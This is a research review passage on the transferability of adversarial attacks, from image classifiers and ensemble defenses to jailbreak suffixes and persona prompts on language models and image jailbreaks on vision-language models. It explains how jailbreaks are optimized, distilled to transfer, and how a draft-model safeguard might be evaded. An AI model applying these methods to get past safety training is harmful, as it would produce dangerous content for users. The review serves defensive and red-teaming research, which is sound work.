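Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tried to predict transfer without making any attacks, by comparing what happens inside the networks. They compared 20 convolutional networks, from AlexNet to DenseNet-201, using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely two layers match in which inputs they represent as similar. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and they averaged it over the layers of each pair of networks.

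Scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, with a mean of 0.45. The researchers compared them with transfer rates for 14 versions of about ten attacks, using four kinds of correlation, and found no consistent relationship. A refined score that compared only layers at similar depths did no better. SqueezeNet 1.1 and MNASNet 0.5 were the most similar pair, but the transfer rate between them was among the lowest.

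A decision tree seemed to do better. Given the similarity of two networks and the number of layers in each, it predicted transfer rates to within one percentage point for 74–96% of pairs with black-box attacks, and for 71–91% with Carlini–Wagner attacks, which search for the smallest alteration that works. With all attacks combined, it was that accurate for only 4–8% of pairs. Even the accurate predictions may depend little on similarity. The number of layers nearly identifies a network, and the researchers split the pairs at random, so the tree had usually been trained on other pairs with the same target. It could have learned that attacks succeed less often on SqueezeNet (68% on average) than on the largest RegNet (87%).

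Some of the underlying transfer rates are also hard to reconcile with other work. Targeted attacks by projected gradient descent transferred 75% of the time and untargeted ones 46%, whereas Liu and colleagues found that untargeted attacks transferred better. Carlini–Wagner attacks transferred 92–93% of the time, but Waseda and colleagues found that they hardly transferred at all, as expected when the changes to an image are barely large enough to fool the source network. Several attacks succeeded more often on other networks than the average attack did on its own source network, which was about 87%. Klause and Bunzel don't report a perturbation budget or a number of images that might explain these results. Their failure to find a correlation is therefore weak evidence that representational similarity and transfer are unrelated, particularly because the 20 networks differed so little in CKA.

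### Architecture and shared data

Networks trained on the same photographs share as few as 15% of their successful attacks. This is consistent with transfer coming from features in the data, because ImageNet contains many faint patterns that predict the labels and a network needs only some of them. The five architectures that Ilyas and colleagues tested differed in how well they learned the patterns that a ResNet-50 used. One possible reason, which Hwang and colleagues mention, is that convolutions tend to preserve fine detail in an image while self-attention tends to smooth it away. On this view, the data determine which features are available, and the architecture and training recipe determine which of them a network learns.

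In a recent benchmark, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked a ResNet-50 and tested the resulting examples on three other convolutional networks and four transformers, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. A plain iterative attack fooled the convolutional networks 18–37% of the time and the transformers 8–16%. GRA, an attack designed to transfer between models, raised these rates to 82–85% and 46–73%. With both attacks, every convolutional network was easier to fool than every transformer.

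With a single source, this could also mean that transformers are harder to fool in general, but two other results count against that. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical images, 91–93% of attacks transferred between transformers and 72–82% between convolutional networks, so transformers can be very vulnerable to attacks made on other transformers. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* found that attacks made on a ResNet-152 worked better on a ResNet-50 than on the weaker ResNet-18, so similarity to the source seems to have mattered more than the weakness of the target.

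Liu and colleagues, however, saw no clear advantage for attacks within the ResNet family. Examples made against VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 83% of the time, and those made against the two other ResNets fooled it 79% and 82% of the time. With 100 images, gaps this small could easily be due to chance. The images were also heavily altered, which left little room for architecture to make a difference.

None of these comparisons can show whether architecture or training data matters more, because the training data hardly varied. A direct test would keep the architecture fixed and vary the training images. Hwang and colleagues unintentionally came close to such a test, since two of the 22 ResNet-50s in their comparison of recipes were also trained on around a billion unlabeled images. But the published mean of 3.27 combines those two with the other 20, so the effect of the extra data cannot be separated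 from that of the recipes.

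## Experiments that make models more or less alike

Published networks usually differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference affects transfer. A better test is to change a network and measure transfer before and after. If only the source network changes, the target remains as easy to fool as before, so any difference in transfer must come from the change to the source.

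### Matching another model's outputs

Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, briefly trained a source network further to imitate a second network, the witness. Both networks assign probabilities to the 1,000 ImageNet labels for each training image, and the extra training reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero when they are identical. The researchers then attacked the source with a budget of 4/255 and tested the attacks on ten target networks, using only images that source and target both classified correctly and attacks that fooled the source. Direct attacks fooled every target 100% of the time.

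| Source | Witness | Attacks that fooled VGG-19 | Attacks that fooled ViT-S/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 43% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | Another ResNet-50 | 50% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | 68% | 24% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | 33% | 19% |
| ViT-B/16 | None | 22% | 45% |
| ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | 37% | 82% |
| ViT-B/16 | ViT-T/16 | 33% | 90% |

Training one network to imitate another often made attacks created on the first network transfer much better to other models, but its closer resemblance to the network it imitated is probably not the main reason. When the transformer ViT-B/16 imitated the convolutional ResNet-50, its attacks improved far more against another transformer than against the convolutional VGG-19. When ResNet-50 imitated ViT-B/16, its attacks transferred worse to both of these targets.

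The extra training also made the source smoother. The average length of its input gradient on ordinary images fell from 0.056 to 0.032 when ResNet-50 imitated ResNet-18, and from 0.060 to 0.029 when ViT-B/16 imitated ViT-T/16. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the witness's probabilities, which might be 80% cat and 15% lynx where the usual training label is just "cat". Zhang and colleagues had already found that smoother networks tend to be better sources, which would explain why a convolutional witness helped against transformers. The type of witness made a smaller difference. ViT-B/16's attacks improved slightly more with the convolutional witness when the target was VGG-19, and with the transformer witness when it was ViT-S/16.

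In another test, adversarial examples made by attacking the original ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 together fooled VGG-19 76% of the time. Examples made by attacking only the ResNet-50 that had imitated ResNet-18 fooled it 91% of the time. Imitation therefore made ResNet-50 more useful for finding weaknesses that VGG-19 already had, in addition to passing on information about ResNet-18.

### Slightly hardened sources

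Attacks made on slightly hardened networks also transfer better, which Zhang and colleagues explained mainly by smoothness. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, proposed that hardened networks rely on more universal features. In their view, many non-robust features are small parts of larger patterns that people also recognize, such as a cat's whiskers. An attack on a hardened network has to change the larger pattern, whereas an attack on an ordinary network may change only the small parts that network uses. Changing the larger pattern also changes the small parts that various ordinary networks use.

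Springer and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of feature are connected by training a network on non-robust features, using Ilyas and colleagues' relabeling method with fixed wrong labels. They then tested it on images built to contain only the features that a hardened network used. If the two kinds were unrelated, the network should have done no better than guessing. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, it was right 22–24% of the time, about twice the 11% expected by chance. On CIFAR-10, it was right 11–14% of the time, barely above chance at 10%.

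The ImageNet result is reasonable evidence that the features are connected, but it doesn't establish that the connection causes the better transfer. Hardening makes a network smoother and also changes its features, so a test to separate the two effects would have to smooth the source network without changing which features it uses.

### Hardening and similarity between architectures

If hardened networks rely on universal features, hardening should make different architectures more alike. *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) found that it does, after correcting a flaw in the usual way of measuring similarity. The usual method can make two networks seem similar when they detect different features that tend to appear together. In *a better index of similarity*, a blog post about the work, Jones gives the example of one network that detects cats'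 ears and another that detects their tails, which usually appear together in ordinary photographs.

To separate such features, the researchers start with a photograph of, say, a toucan and alter it until one network's internal activations match those for a cat. This adds only the features that the network uses, so the tail detector produces a toucan with a cat's tail. The ear detector doesn't respond to this image, showing that the two networks use different features. Across nine ImageNet architectures, the average similarity score (CKA) was 0.67 on ordinary photographs and much lower on the altered ones. As networks became more robust, they became more similar to every other architecture. The flaw may also help explain why Klause and Bunzel, who relied on CKA, found no consistent relationship between similarity and transfer.

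In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) independently developed nearly the same measure and found that hardening made ResNets and VGG networks more alike on CIFAR-10. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) only partly confirmed the pattern. Using four measures of similarity, they found that hardened networks trained on the full ImageNet were more alike internally. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, the pattern was consistent only for the altered images.

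The hardened networks also agreed less often than ordinary networks on the labels of unaltered photographs. Lower accuracy can't fully explain this, although less accurate networks do have more room to disagree. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced the final layer of each hardened network with a newly trained one, the networks became less accurate, yet most pairs agreed more often than before. The disagreement therefore seems to come largely from how the final layers use features the networks share.

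These studies measured similarity without testing attacks. Their results are consistent with Awad and colleagues' finding that attacks made on hardened networks work especially well on other hardened networks. But hardening also changes how easy the target is to fool, so this agreement doesn't prove that the similarity causes the transfer.

### Training for unlike gradients

Other researchers have tried to reduce transfer within an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are averaged. If an attack on one member leaves the others unaffected, the ensemble may still give the right answer. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, trained N networks together to minimize

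(1/N) Σ Jᵢ + λ · log Σ exp(cos(gₐ, g_b))

The first term is the networks' average loss on the training images. The second, the gradient alignment loss, is a sum over every pair of networks a and b, whose input gradients are gₐ and g_b. It is a smooth substitute for the largest cosine between any two gradients, and it is weighted by λ, which is 0.5 in the paper.

They tested the method on five ResNet-20s trained on CIFAR-10, with attacks made on a separately trained ensemble of the same architecture. The method lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.9% to 84.0%. It raised accuracy from 8.6% to 67.7% under a plain iterative attack with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), and from 10.2% to 50.0% under an iterative attack with momentum. When the momentum attack had a budget of 0.09, accuracy rose only from 6.3% to 11.7%.

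Mixing architectures did not protect an ensemble as well as the extra loss did. An ordinary ensemble of two ResNets and three simpler convolutional networks was right 10.6% of the time under the momentum attack at 0.03, about the same as the five ResNet-20s. The attacker in this test had trained an ensemble with the same mix of architectures.

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested only transferred attacks and didn't report how often attacks transferred between ensemble members. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) later trained three ResNet-20s with the gradient alignment loss and found that more than 80% of attacks still transferred between two of them.

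### Why the gradients must also change slowly

This failure is consistent with the *TRS* result that dissimilar gradients guarantee low transfer only between smooth networks. If the networks aren't smooth, their gradients may start at right angles but turn towards each other as an attack alters the image. Suppose both gradients start with a length of 2. For them to point the same way, at least one must turn by 45 degrees or more, which requires a change of at least 2 · sin 45°, or about 1.4. If the attack can move the image by at most 0.5, and each gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, they can't line up when β is below 2.8. With a larger β they might, so a low cosine between the gradients at the original image doesn't guarantee low transfer.

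The *TRS* method therefore adds two penalties for each pair of networks, F and G:

λₐ · |cos(g_F, g_G)| + λ_b · max(‖g_F(x̂)‖ + ‖g_G(x̂)‖)

The first penalty is smallest when the networks' gradients are at right angles. The gradient alignment loss is instead smallest when they point in opposite directions, so that a change that makes one network wrong makes the other more confident in the right answer. The second penalty shortens the gradients at x̂, the point near the training image where they are longest, which tends to make the networks smoother everywhere near that image.

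On MNIST, the ensemble trained only for unlike gradients got every digit wrong under an iterative white-box attack, but 66.2% right under a one-step attack with the same budget. Testing with only the one-step attack would therefore have hidden much of the problem. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble trained with both penalties was right 50.5% of the time under a 50-step white-box attack with a budget of 0.01, but only 15.1% of the time with a budget of 0.02. The paper describes the loss of accuracy on unaltered images as negligible.

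Transfer between the ensemble's members was also low, but part of the benefit comes from making each network harder to fool. The smoothness penalty contributed slightly more to the ensemble's robustness than the gradient penalty did. The MNIST ensemble trained with both penalties was still right only 1.4% of the time under an attack that set no fixed limit on the size of the change and only weighed that size against its effect.

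### Training for unlike weaknesses

Yang and colleagues instead trained each network to resist the alterations that fool the others. Take a photograph of a cat, x_c, and one of a dog, x_d. For network j, they look for an image z that minimizes

‖fⱼ(z) − fⱼ(x_d)‖²

where fⱼ gives the activations in one of the network's layers and no pixel of z may differ from x_c by more than a small budget. The result still looks like a cat, but network j processes it much as it would process a dog. Calling this image zⱼ, they then train every other network i to minimize

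Σ Lᵢ(zⱼ, cat)

where the sum runs over all the networks except i, and Lᵢ is network i's loss for the label "cat". Network i therefore has to recognize the cat by features that the alteration didn't change. These may be non-robust too, as long as they differ from those of network j. The networks take turns, so each one keeps adapting to the others' current weaknesses.

With three ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, only 3–6% of the attacks that fooled one network also fooled another at a budget of 0.03. The rate was 60–70% with ADP, an earlier method that makes the networks spread their probabilities differently over the wrong labels. The table gives the accuracy of complete three-network ensembles. To test transferred attacks, Yang and colleagues used ordinary ensembles to make 30 altered versions of each image, and counted an image as correct only if the tested ensemble classified all 30 correctly.

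| Training method | Unaltered images | Transferred attacks, budget 0.03 | White-box, budget 0.01 | White-box, budget 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Gradient alignment loss | 88.3% | 39.8% | 9.3% | 0% |
| DVERGE | 91.3% | 51.0% | 37.4% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 73.2% | 69.1% | 48.2% |

DVERGE nearly eliminated transfer between the three networks and lowered accuracy by only 2.6 percentage points, but a direct attack with a budget of 0.03 still fooled the ensemble almost every time. *TRS* repeated the white-box test at 0.01 and got almost the same result, 37.1%. Low transfer between these networks therefore means that their weaknesses are separate, though each network may still have many.

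An attacker who knows all the networks in an ensemble can exploit their separate weaknesses in a single image. Suppose three networks are linear, every pixel has a slope of the same size, and the signs of the slopes are unrelated across networks. An attack on one network then has no effect, on average, on the other two. But the attacker can move each pixel in the direction that raises the loss of at least two of the three. For any one network, this direction is right for three quarters of the pixels and wrong for the rest, so the attack has half its full effect on all three networks at once. Doubling the perturbation budget restores the full effect. Real networks aren't linear, but the example explains how an ensemble can fail under a slightly larger attack even when attacks barely transfer between its networks.

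Adversarial training, by contrast, makes each network harder to fool but lowers accuracy much more. Combining it with DVERGE recovered some of the lost accuracy, raising it to 81.4%, but slightly reduced accuracy under white-box attacks at 0.03, to 44.1%. Later work has explored similar combinations. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes one method that adds adversarial training against a variety of public models, and another that uses faster, weaker attacks and pushes the networks' internal representations apart. *LOTOS* (2024) makes the networks orthogonal to one another at each layer.

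Weaknesses were also harder to separate in larger ensembles. In one DVERGE ensemble of five networks, trained with a larger budget, 79% of the attacks on one network also fooled a second network, and 48% transferred in the opposite direction. Yang and colleagues did not explain this. There may not have been enough different features for five networks, or the training may have failed to find them.

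Separate ensembles trained with DVERGE also share some weaknesses. When the attacker used such ensembles instead of ordinary ones, the three-network ensemble's accuracy at a budget of 0.03 fell from 51.0% to 23.8%. Training had made its weaknesses less like those of ordinary networks, but they still partly overlapped with those of other networks trained in the same way.

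## Experiments with text jailbreaks on language models

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked small open chat models with optimized suffixes and found that the suffixes also worked on several leading commercial models. In each of 500 rounds, their program uses gradients to shortlist changes to a suffix that should make the source model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing, then tries them and keeps the best. To find a suffix that works widely, it combines the results from 25 harmful requests and several source models.

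The source models were versions of Vicuna and Guanaco, open chat models built on Meta's Llama. A single suffix made by attacking only the smaller Vicuna worked on that model for 98% of new requests. Zou and colleagues then took suffixes made against several source models and tried them on commercial models, using 388 new requests.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
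| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of two suffixes made against two Vicunas | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| One suffix made against two Vicunas and two Guanacos | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

Later papers often quote the figures in the last row, but these allow the attacker four tries at each request. On PaLM-2, the attacker also got eight tries per suffix because the model's answers were random, making up to 32 tries per request. A single suffix worked much less often, and almost never on Claude 2.

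The fourth suffix joined the other three together. It raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 to 79.6%, but its rate on GPT-4 was 24.2%, lower than the single suffix's. GPT-4 often failed to interpret the long string and responded with a request for clarification. These failures lower the measured transfer rate, even though they had little to do with the model's safety training.

Searching for longer could also reduce transfer. In one run, the success rate on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, while the suffix kept improving slightly on its source models. Kurakin and colleagues had suspected the same kind of overfitting in their iterative image attacks.

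Some of the transfer may come from the source models' chat training. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, so it may have picked up some of ChatGPT's weaknesses along with its style. Zou and colleagues tried several kinds of source model and got the highest average transfer from Llama models trained on Claude's answers. That average covers a range of target models, so it doesn't show that the suffixes worked especially well on Claude.

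### Models with stronger safety training

Later tests on open models found much less transfer. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tried optimized suffixes on 13 open models and found inconsistent transfer. The results depended heavily on whether developers had only fine-tuned a model on examples of good answers or had also used preference optimization, which trains on pairs of answers with the better one marked. Models with preference optimization were extremely hard to jailbreak, even with suffixes made directly against them.

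Low transfer to a model that resists nearly all attacks is weak evidence that its vulnerabilities differ from the source model's, because it would resist most transferred attacks anyway. A comparison within one model family is more informative. In the published version of their study, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) report that suffixes made against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model failed on the 13-billion-parameter one, and vice versa. Two other published attacks also failed to transfer to many of the models tested.

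The two groups' results differ even for direct attacks. Zou and colleagues had found a single suffix that worked on the smaller Llama 2 chat model for 84% of new requests, although this model had gone through preference optimization. The groups may have searched for different lengths of time or counted different answers as harmful, which could explain the gap.

*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reported that a suffix made against one model with one request can work on many requests and transfer to other models, a more alarming conclusion than that of Meade and colleagues. Both findings can be true if some suffixes transfer much better than others. An attacker can pick the best of many suffixes, while an average over all of them includes those that work only on the model they were made against.

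*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* examined the models' internal activations to explain this variation. Many chat models have a refusal direction, a pattern of activation that is strong when the model is about to refuse. Transfer was more likely when the request alone activated this direction only weakly, and when the suffix pushed the activations further away from it. Larger shifts in other directions were also associated with transfer. Similarity in meaning between requests mattered little. A suffix's transfer rate thus depends partly on the requests chosen and on the suffix's strength, neither of which is a shared property of the models.

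Angell (2026) said in a talk on jailbreak transfer that, by February 2026, suffix attacks no longer worked well on most models. Angell presented a much broader study that also covered role-play, ciphers and other jailbreaks.

### Measuring strength, success and similarity

Angell and colleagues wanted to predict which jailbreaks would transfer between which models. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 inputs, then drew ten answers to each input from every model, about two million in all. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful and harmful).

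The strength of a jailbreak on a model is the mean of its ten scores, and its success is the highest of the ten:

strength = (1/10) Σ scoreⱼ

success = max scoreⱼ

If nine answers score 0 and one scores 0.9, the strength is 0.09 but the success is 0.9. The researchers counted a jailbreak as working on the target if its success was at least 0.5, so this one would count. For nearly one input in five, the ten answers included both a 0 and a 1, so a test with a single answer could have shown either success or failure. In the talk, Angell said that even ten answers were far too few to catch rare failures.

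To compare the models themselves, the researchers used 10,000 harmless prompts. They recorded each model's activations at the end of every prompt, four fifths of the way through the model's layers, and found, for each prompt, the 100 others with the closest activations. They then measured how much two models agreed on these neighbors.

Suppose they had used only two neighbors per prompt. For a question about baking bread, model A's nearest neighbors might be questions about pizza dough and cake, and model B's might be questions about pizza dough and toasters. The two lists contain three different prompts, one of which appears in both, so the similarity for this question is 1/3. The full measure pools the neighbors of all the prompts:

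similarity = |G_A ∩ G_B| / |G_A ∪ G_B|

where G_A and G_B are the sets of all pairs of a prompt and its neighbor in each model. A similarity of 0.28 means that the models agree on about 44 of each prompt's 100 neighbors, on average. Two models with unrelated activations would agree on about one.

The measure compares only lists of prompts, so it works for models that split text differently or have activations of different lengths, where a cosine between gradients may be undefined. However, the researchers chose the layer that best predicted transfer, which may make the relationship look slightly stronger than it would on new models.

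The researchers measure transfer with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a random jailbreak that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a random jailbreak that failed on the target. Suppose two jailbreaks that worked on the target had strengths of 0.8 and 0.3 on the source, and two that failed had strengths of 0.5 and 0.1. The jailbreak that worked was stronger in three of the four possible comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75. If strength on the source were unrelated to success on the target, the AUROC would be about 0.5.

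Unlike a transfer rate, the AUROC doesn't rise just because the target is easy to break, and it also uses the jailbreaks that failed on the source. But it doesn't correct for the difficulty of each request or strategy, so those that work on every model can push it above 0.5 even for two models that share no particular weakness.

### Similar and dissimilar models

Angell and colleagues averaged the AUROC over both directions of transfer and compared it with the similarity of each pair of models. Pairs with high similarity never had weak transfer, but some pairs with low similarity had strong transfer, so similarity predicted whether strong jailbreaks would transfer only when it was high. Jailbreaks that work on almost every model could explain the strong transfer between dissimilar models, since they raise the AUROC whether or not two models are alike.

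Angell called the overall correlation loose. It was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and the researchers took this as a sign that the relationship strengthens with size. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and they form only 15 pairs. Three of the six are 70-billion-parameter Llamas, so closely related models may account for much of the trend.

Models from the same family also tended to be more similar to each other. Developers often train them on the same data, or train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Either practice could produce shared vulnerabilities directly, in which case similarity would predict transfer without causing it.

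A listener at the talk objected that a model should represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, even though it complies with harmful requests before the training and refuses them afterwards. Angell accepted that such counterexamples exist, but argued that harmless prompts are a more demanding test. If similarity on prompts unrelated to refusal still predicts transfer, something more general than refusal training must be involved.

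*One Leak Away* (2025) supports this argument for closely related models. It trained simple classifiers on an original model's activations to predict which jailbreaks would also work on versions fine-tuned by other developers. For models derived from a Llama 2 chat model, the predictions were right at least about 75% of the time on a fine-tuned version not used to train the classifiers. Activations from the middle layers onwards gave the best predictions. This suggests that much of what determines transfer survives fine-tuning.

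Rotating one model's activations doesn't change the similarity score, so even a perfect score wouldn't guarantee that soft prompts transfer. They failed to transfer in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*.

### Training one model to imitate another

Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity causes transfer by making models more alike through distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). The teachers answered 52,000 instructions, all of them harmless. This kind of fine-tuning tends to weaken a model's refusals, so the researchers added 5,120 of the student's own refusals to the training data.

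| Teacher | Student |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | Qwen 2.5, 14 billion |

Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 for the largest pair, and by 0.10 to 0.12 for the other two. These gains are substantial, since few pairs among the original 20 models exceeded 0.5. Distillation between models of the same family hardly changed their similarity, perhaps because they already shared so much training.

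The researchers then measured how well jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked on the teacher. Their average success rose during distillation for all three pairs, regardless of the threshold for counting a jailbreak as strong. The researchers also optimized new suffixes against each student before and after distillation. The suffixes optimized after distillation transferred better to the teacher. The gain was marginal for the smallest pair and much larger for the bigger ones, reaching almost 50% in one case.

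The first preprint said that similarity "causally" improves transfer. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026, says that distillation "systematically" increases transfer. The weaker wording is better because distillation changes more than similarity. Ma and colleagues had found that imitating another network can make an image classifier a better source of attacks on many targets, including ones it had not imitated. Testing the students' jailbreaks on a language model not involved in the distillation would help to separate a general improvement from a closer match with the teacher.

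A transfer rate can also rise because the student becomes safer. Suppose 1,000 jailbreaks are strong on a student and 400 of them also work on its teacher, so the transfer rate is 40%. If the student then becomes resistant to 300 of the jailbreaks that fail on the teacher, the rate rises to 400 out of 700, or 57%, although the two models share no more weaknesses than before.

Something like this happened with one well-known persona prompt. Its average strength was almost 0.9 on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and far lower on Qwen's teacher, a Llama model. After distillation, Qwen refused the prompt much more often, even though the training data included no jailbreaks. Angell couldn't tell whether this resistance came from the teacher or from the fine-tuning itself. Either way, the prompt's 313 variants would have dropped out of the group of strong jailbreaks, which would have raised the measured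 transfer.

The results with new suffixes are harder to explain this way, because the researchers made a separate set for each version of the student. But here too, they counted only the suffixes that worked on the student, and only stronger suffixes work on a student that is harder to break.

### Persona and cipher attacks

The ICLR version adds a comparison of persona attacks, which use ordinary language, with cipher attacks, which disguise the request, for example by encoding it or removing its vowels. Persona attacks transferred far more often. The proposed reason is that models represent ordinary language in similar ways, while a cipher has to exploit a quirk of one model.

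A simpler explanation for at least some of the difference is that models vary in how well they decode disguised requests, which they must do before they can give a harmful answer. In an example from Angell's talk, a model that received a request without vowels only half understood it and gave harmless advice. The judge scores such an answer near 0, as it would a refusal. Comparing how well each model decodes harmless messages in the same cipher would show how much of the difference is due to ability.

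Persona attacks don't work on every model either. Angell estimates that the prompt which reliably jailbroke Qwen was very effective on only three to six of the 20 models and weak on the rest.

Angell and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks succeed because of flaws in how models represent their input, not merely because safety training fails to cover unusual prompts. Chang and colleagues' findings fit the claim about representations, since models with identical safety training broke on different prompts when their pretraining runs differed. But Meade and colleagues found that the type of safety training greatly affected how easily a model breaks. Pretraining may have more influence on which jailbreaks work best on a model, while safety training may have more influence on how many work.

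The evidence covers only three model families and single prompts, whereas real attackers can build up to a harmful request over a long conversation. GPT-4o-mini was also the only judge, so any mistakes it repeated across models could exaggerate the overlap between them.

Researchers can't calculate the similarity score for closed commercial models because it requires a model's internal activations. An attacker could still train an open model on a commercial model's harmless answers, but couldn't check how similar the two had become. Most evidence about shared vulnerabilities in closed models comes from attacks that people wrote against them.

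### From large models to small ones

Attackers usually make jailbreaks on a small model and hope they will work on a larger one. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, tested transfer from large models to small ones, because a small model vulnerable to the same attacks could serve as a warning system that needs little compute. They made jailbreaks for 50 harmful requests against three large models (Llama 3 70B, Qwen1.5 72B and Phi-3-medium) and tried them on six small models with 125 million to one billion parameters.

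Suffixes from Zou and colleagues' method transferred well to some of the small models, with rates of up to 0.88. Prompts from AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks by repeatedly altering and recombining them, had rates of at most 0.53 and usually below 0.2. These rates are the share of all requests for which the attack worked on both models, so they understate transfer when attacks often failed on the large model.

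The high rates for suffixes are still poor evidence of a shared vulnerability. They occurred mainly on OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M. OPT-125M, released in 2022, never had safety training and would probably have continued many of the harmful requests without any suffix. This could also be why suffixes transferred better than AutoDAN's prompts. A suffix leaves the request in plain words, while AutoDAN surrounds it with text that a tiny model may not be able to follow.

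A small model can serve as a warning system regardless of why it fails, as long as it rarely produces unsafe text in response to harmless prompts. In the design by Cai and colleagues, the small model drafts 20 answers to each prompt before the large model sees it. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, checks the drafts, and the system blocks the prompt if the classifier flags more than 15% of them. Refusals by the small model also count as a warning sign. An attack doesn't have to transfer to the small model every time to be caught, since four unsafe drafts out of 20 are enough.

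Using OPT-125M for the drafts reduced missed attacks by an average of 32% compared with running Llama Guard 2 on the prompt alone. The reduction was 57% for suffix attacks but only 8% for AutoDAN. Compared with running Llama Guard 2 on the large model's actual answer, the average reduction was 17%. This last reduction varied so much between attacks and models that the drafts probably did worse in some cases. Detecting an attack from the drafts took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, whereas waiting for Qwen1.5 72B to finish its answer could take more than five minutes.

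The system handled 98% of harmless prompts correctly, the same as Llama Guard 2 on its own. But the prompts were ordinary writing, reasoning and general-knowledge tasks. Harmless questions about drugs or computer security would be a harder test, because a model without safety training might well give unsafe answers to them.

An attacker who knows about the system could look for jailbreaks that work on the large model but not the small one. Cai and colleagues expect this to be difficult because the two models split text into different tokens. However, Wang and colleagues made image attacks that left a chosen network unaffected more than 99% of the time, and many of AutoDAN's prompts fail on the small models even though they weren't designed to.

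## Why image jailbreaks rarely transfer between vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models and found almost no transfer of image jailbreaks between them, although adversarial images often transfer between classifiers and text jailbreaks often transfer between language models.

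These models were adapter-based, meaning their developers had joined an existing image model to an existing language model. The image model, or vision encoder, turns each patch of an image into a list of numbers. A small network called the projector converts each list to the length of the language model's token embeddings. The language model then processes the converted patches along with the words of the prompt.

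### Images that broke only their source models

Schaeffer and colleagues worked mainly with Prismatic, a public family of models that combines several vision encoders with several language models, and built 18 more models in the same way. To make a jailbreak, they adjusted the pixels of one image until the source model was likely to give harmful answers to a set of training requests. They then tested the image with new requests. Claude 3 Opus rated how harmful and how useful each answer was, and they rescaled the ratings to 0–100%.

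They attacked 30 models one at a time. Every image jailbroke the model it was made against, typically within 500 steps, but none worked on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model. Liu and colleagues had improved transfer between image classifiers by attacking several at once, but that didn't help here. An image made against eight models jailbroke all eight in about as many steps as an attack on a single model, but it didn't work on any others.

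Direct attacks broke every vision-language model that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. The failure to transfer therefore can't be due to the targets being hard to jailbreak, which was a possible explanation in Meade and colleagues' tests.

Niu and colleagues earlier reported that image jailbreaks do transfer between vision-language models. But they counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, even nonsense, and didn't report how often the target models complied without the image. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested one of the published examples on the same target without the image, the model gave nearly the same harmful answer.

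### Nearly identical models

Partial transfer appeared only between models built from the same parts with the same initial values. In one test, the source model was trained on one dataset, and three targets were trained on that dataset plus others. An image made to jailbreak the source scored about 87.5% on it and raised the targets' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. In another test, the targets were later versions of the source. On the version trained for three passes through the data instead of one, the image scored about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack.

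One small change in training eliminated transfer. Developers can train the projector and the language model together from the start, or train the projector alone first and then both together. Images made to attack a model trained in one stage did not work on an otherwise identical model trained in two. The extra stage mainly means that joint training starts from a different projector, so Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that whether an attack transfers depends largely on how image information enters the language model.

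They then took nine of these near-copies, attacked eight at once and tested the image on the ninth. The score was close to the maximum for every target except the two-stage model, on which the image still failed. Attacking two near-copies had worked better than attacking one, but not as well as attacking eight. Eight near-copies of the target were therefore enough for strong transfer, although few attackers will have that many for a commercial model, and attacking eight varied models had produced no transfer.

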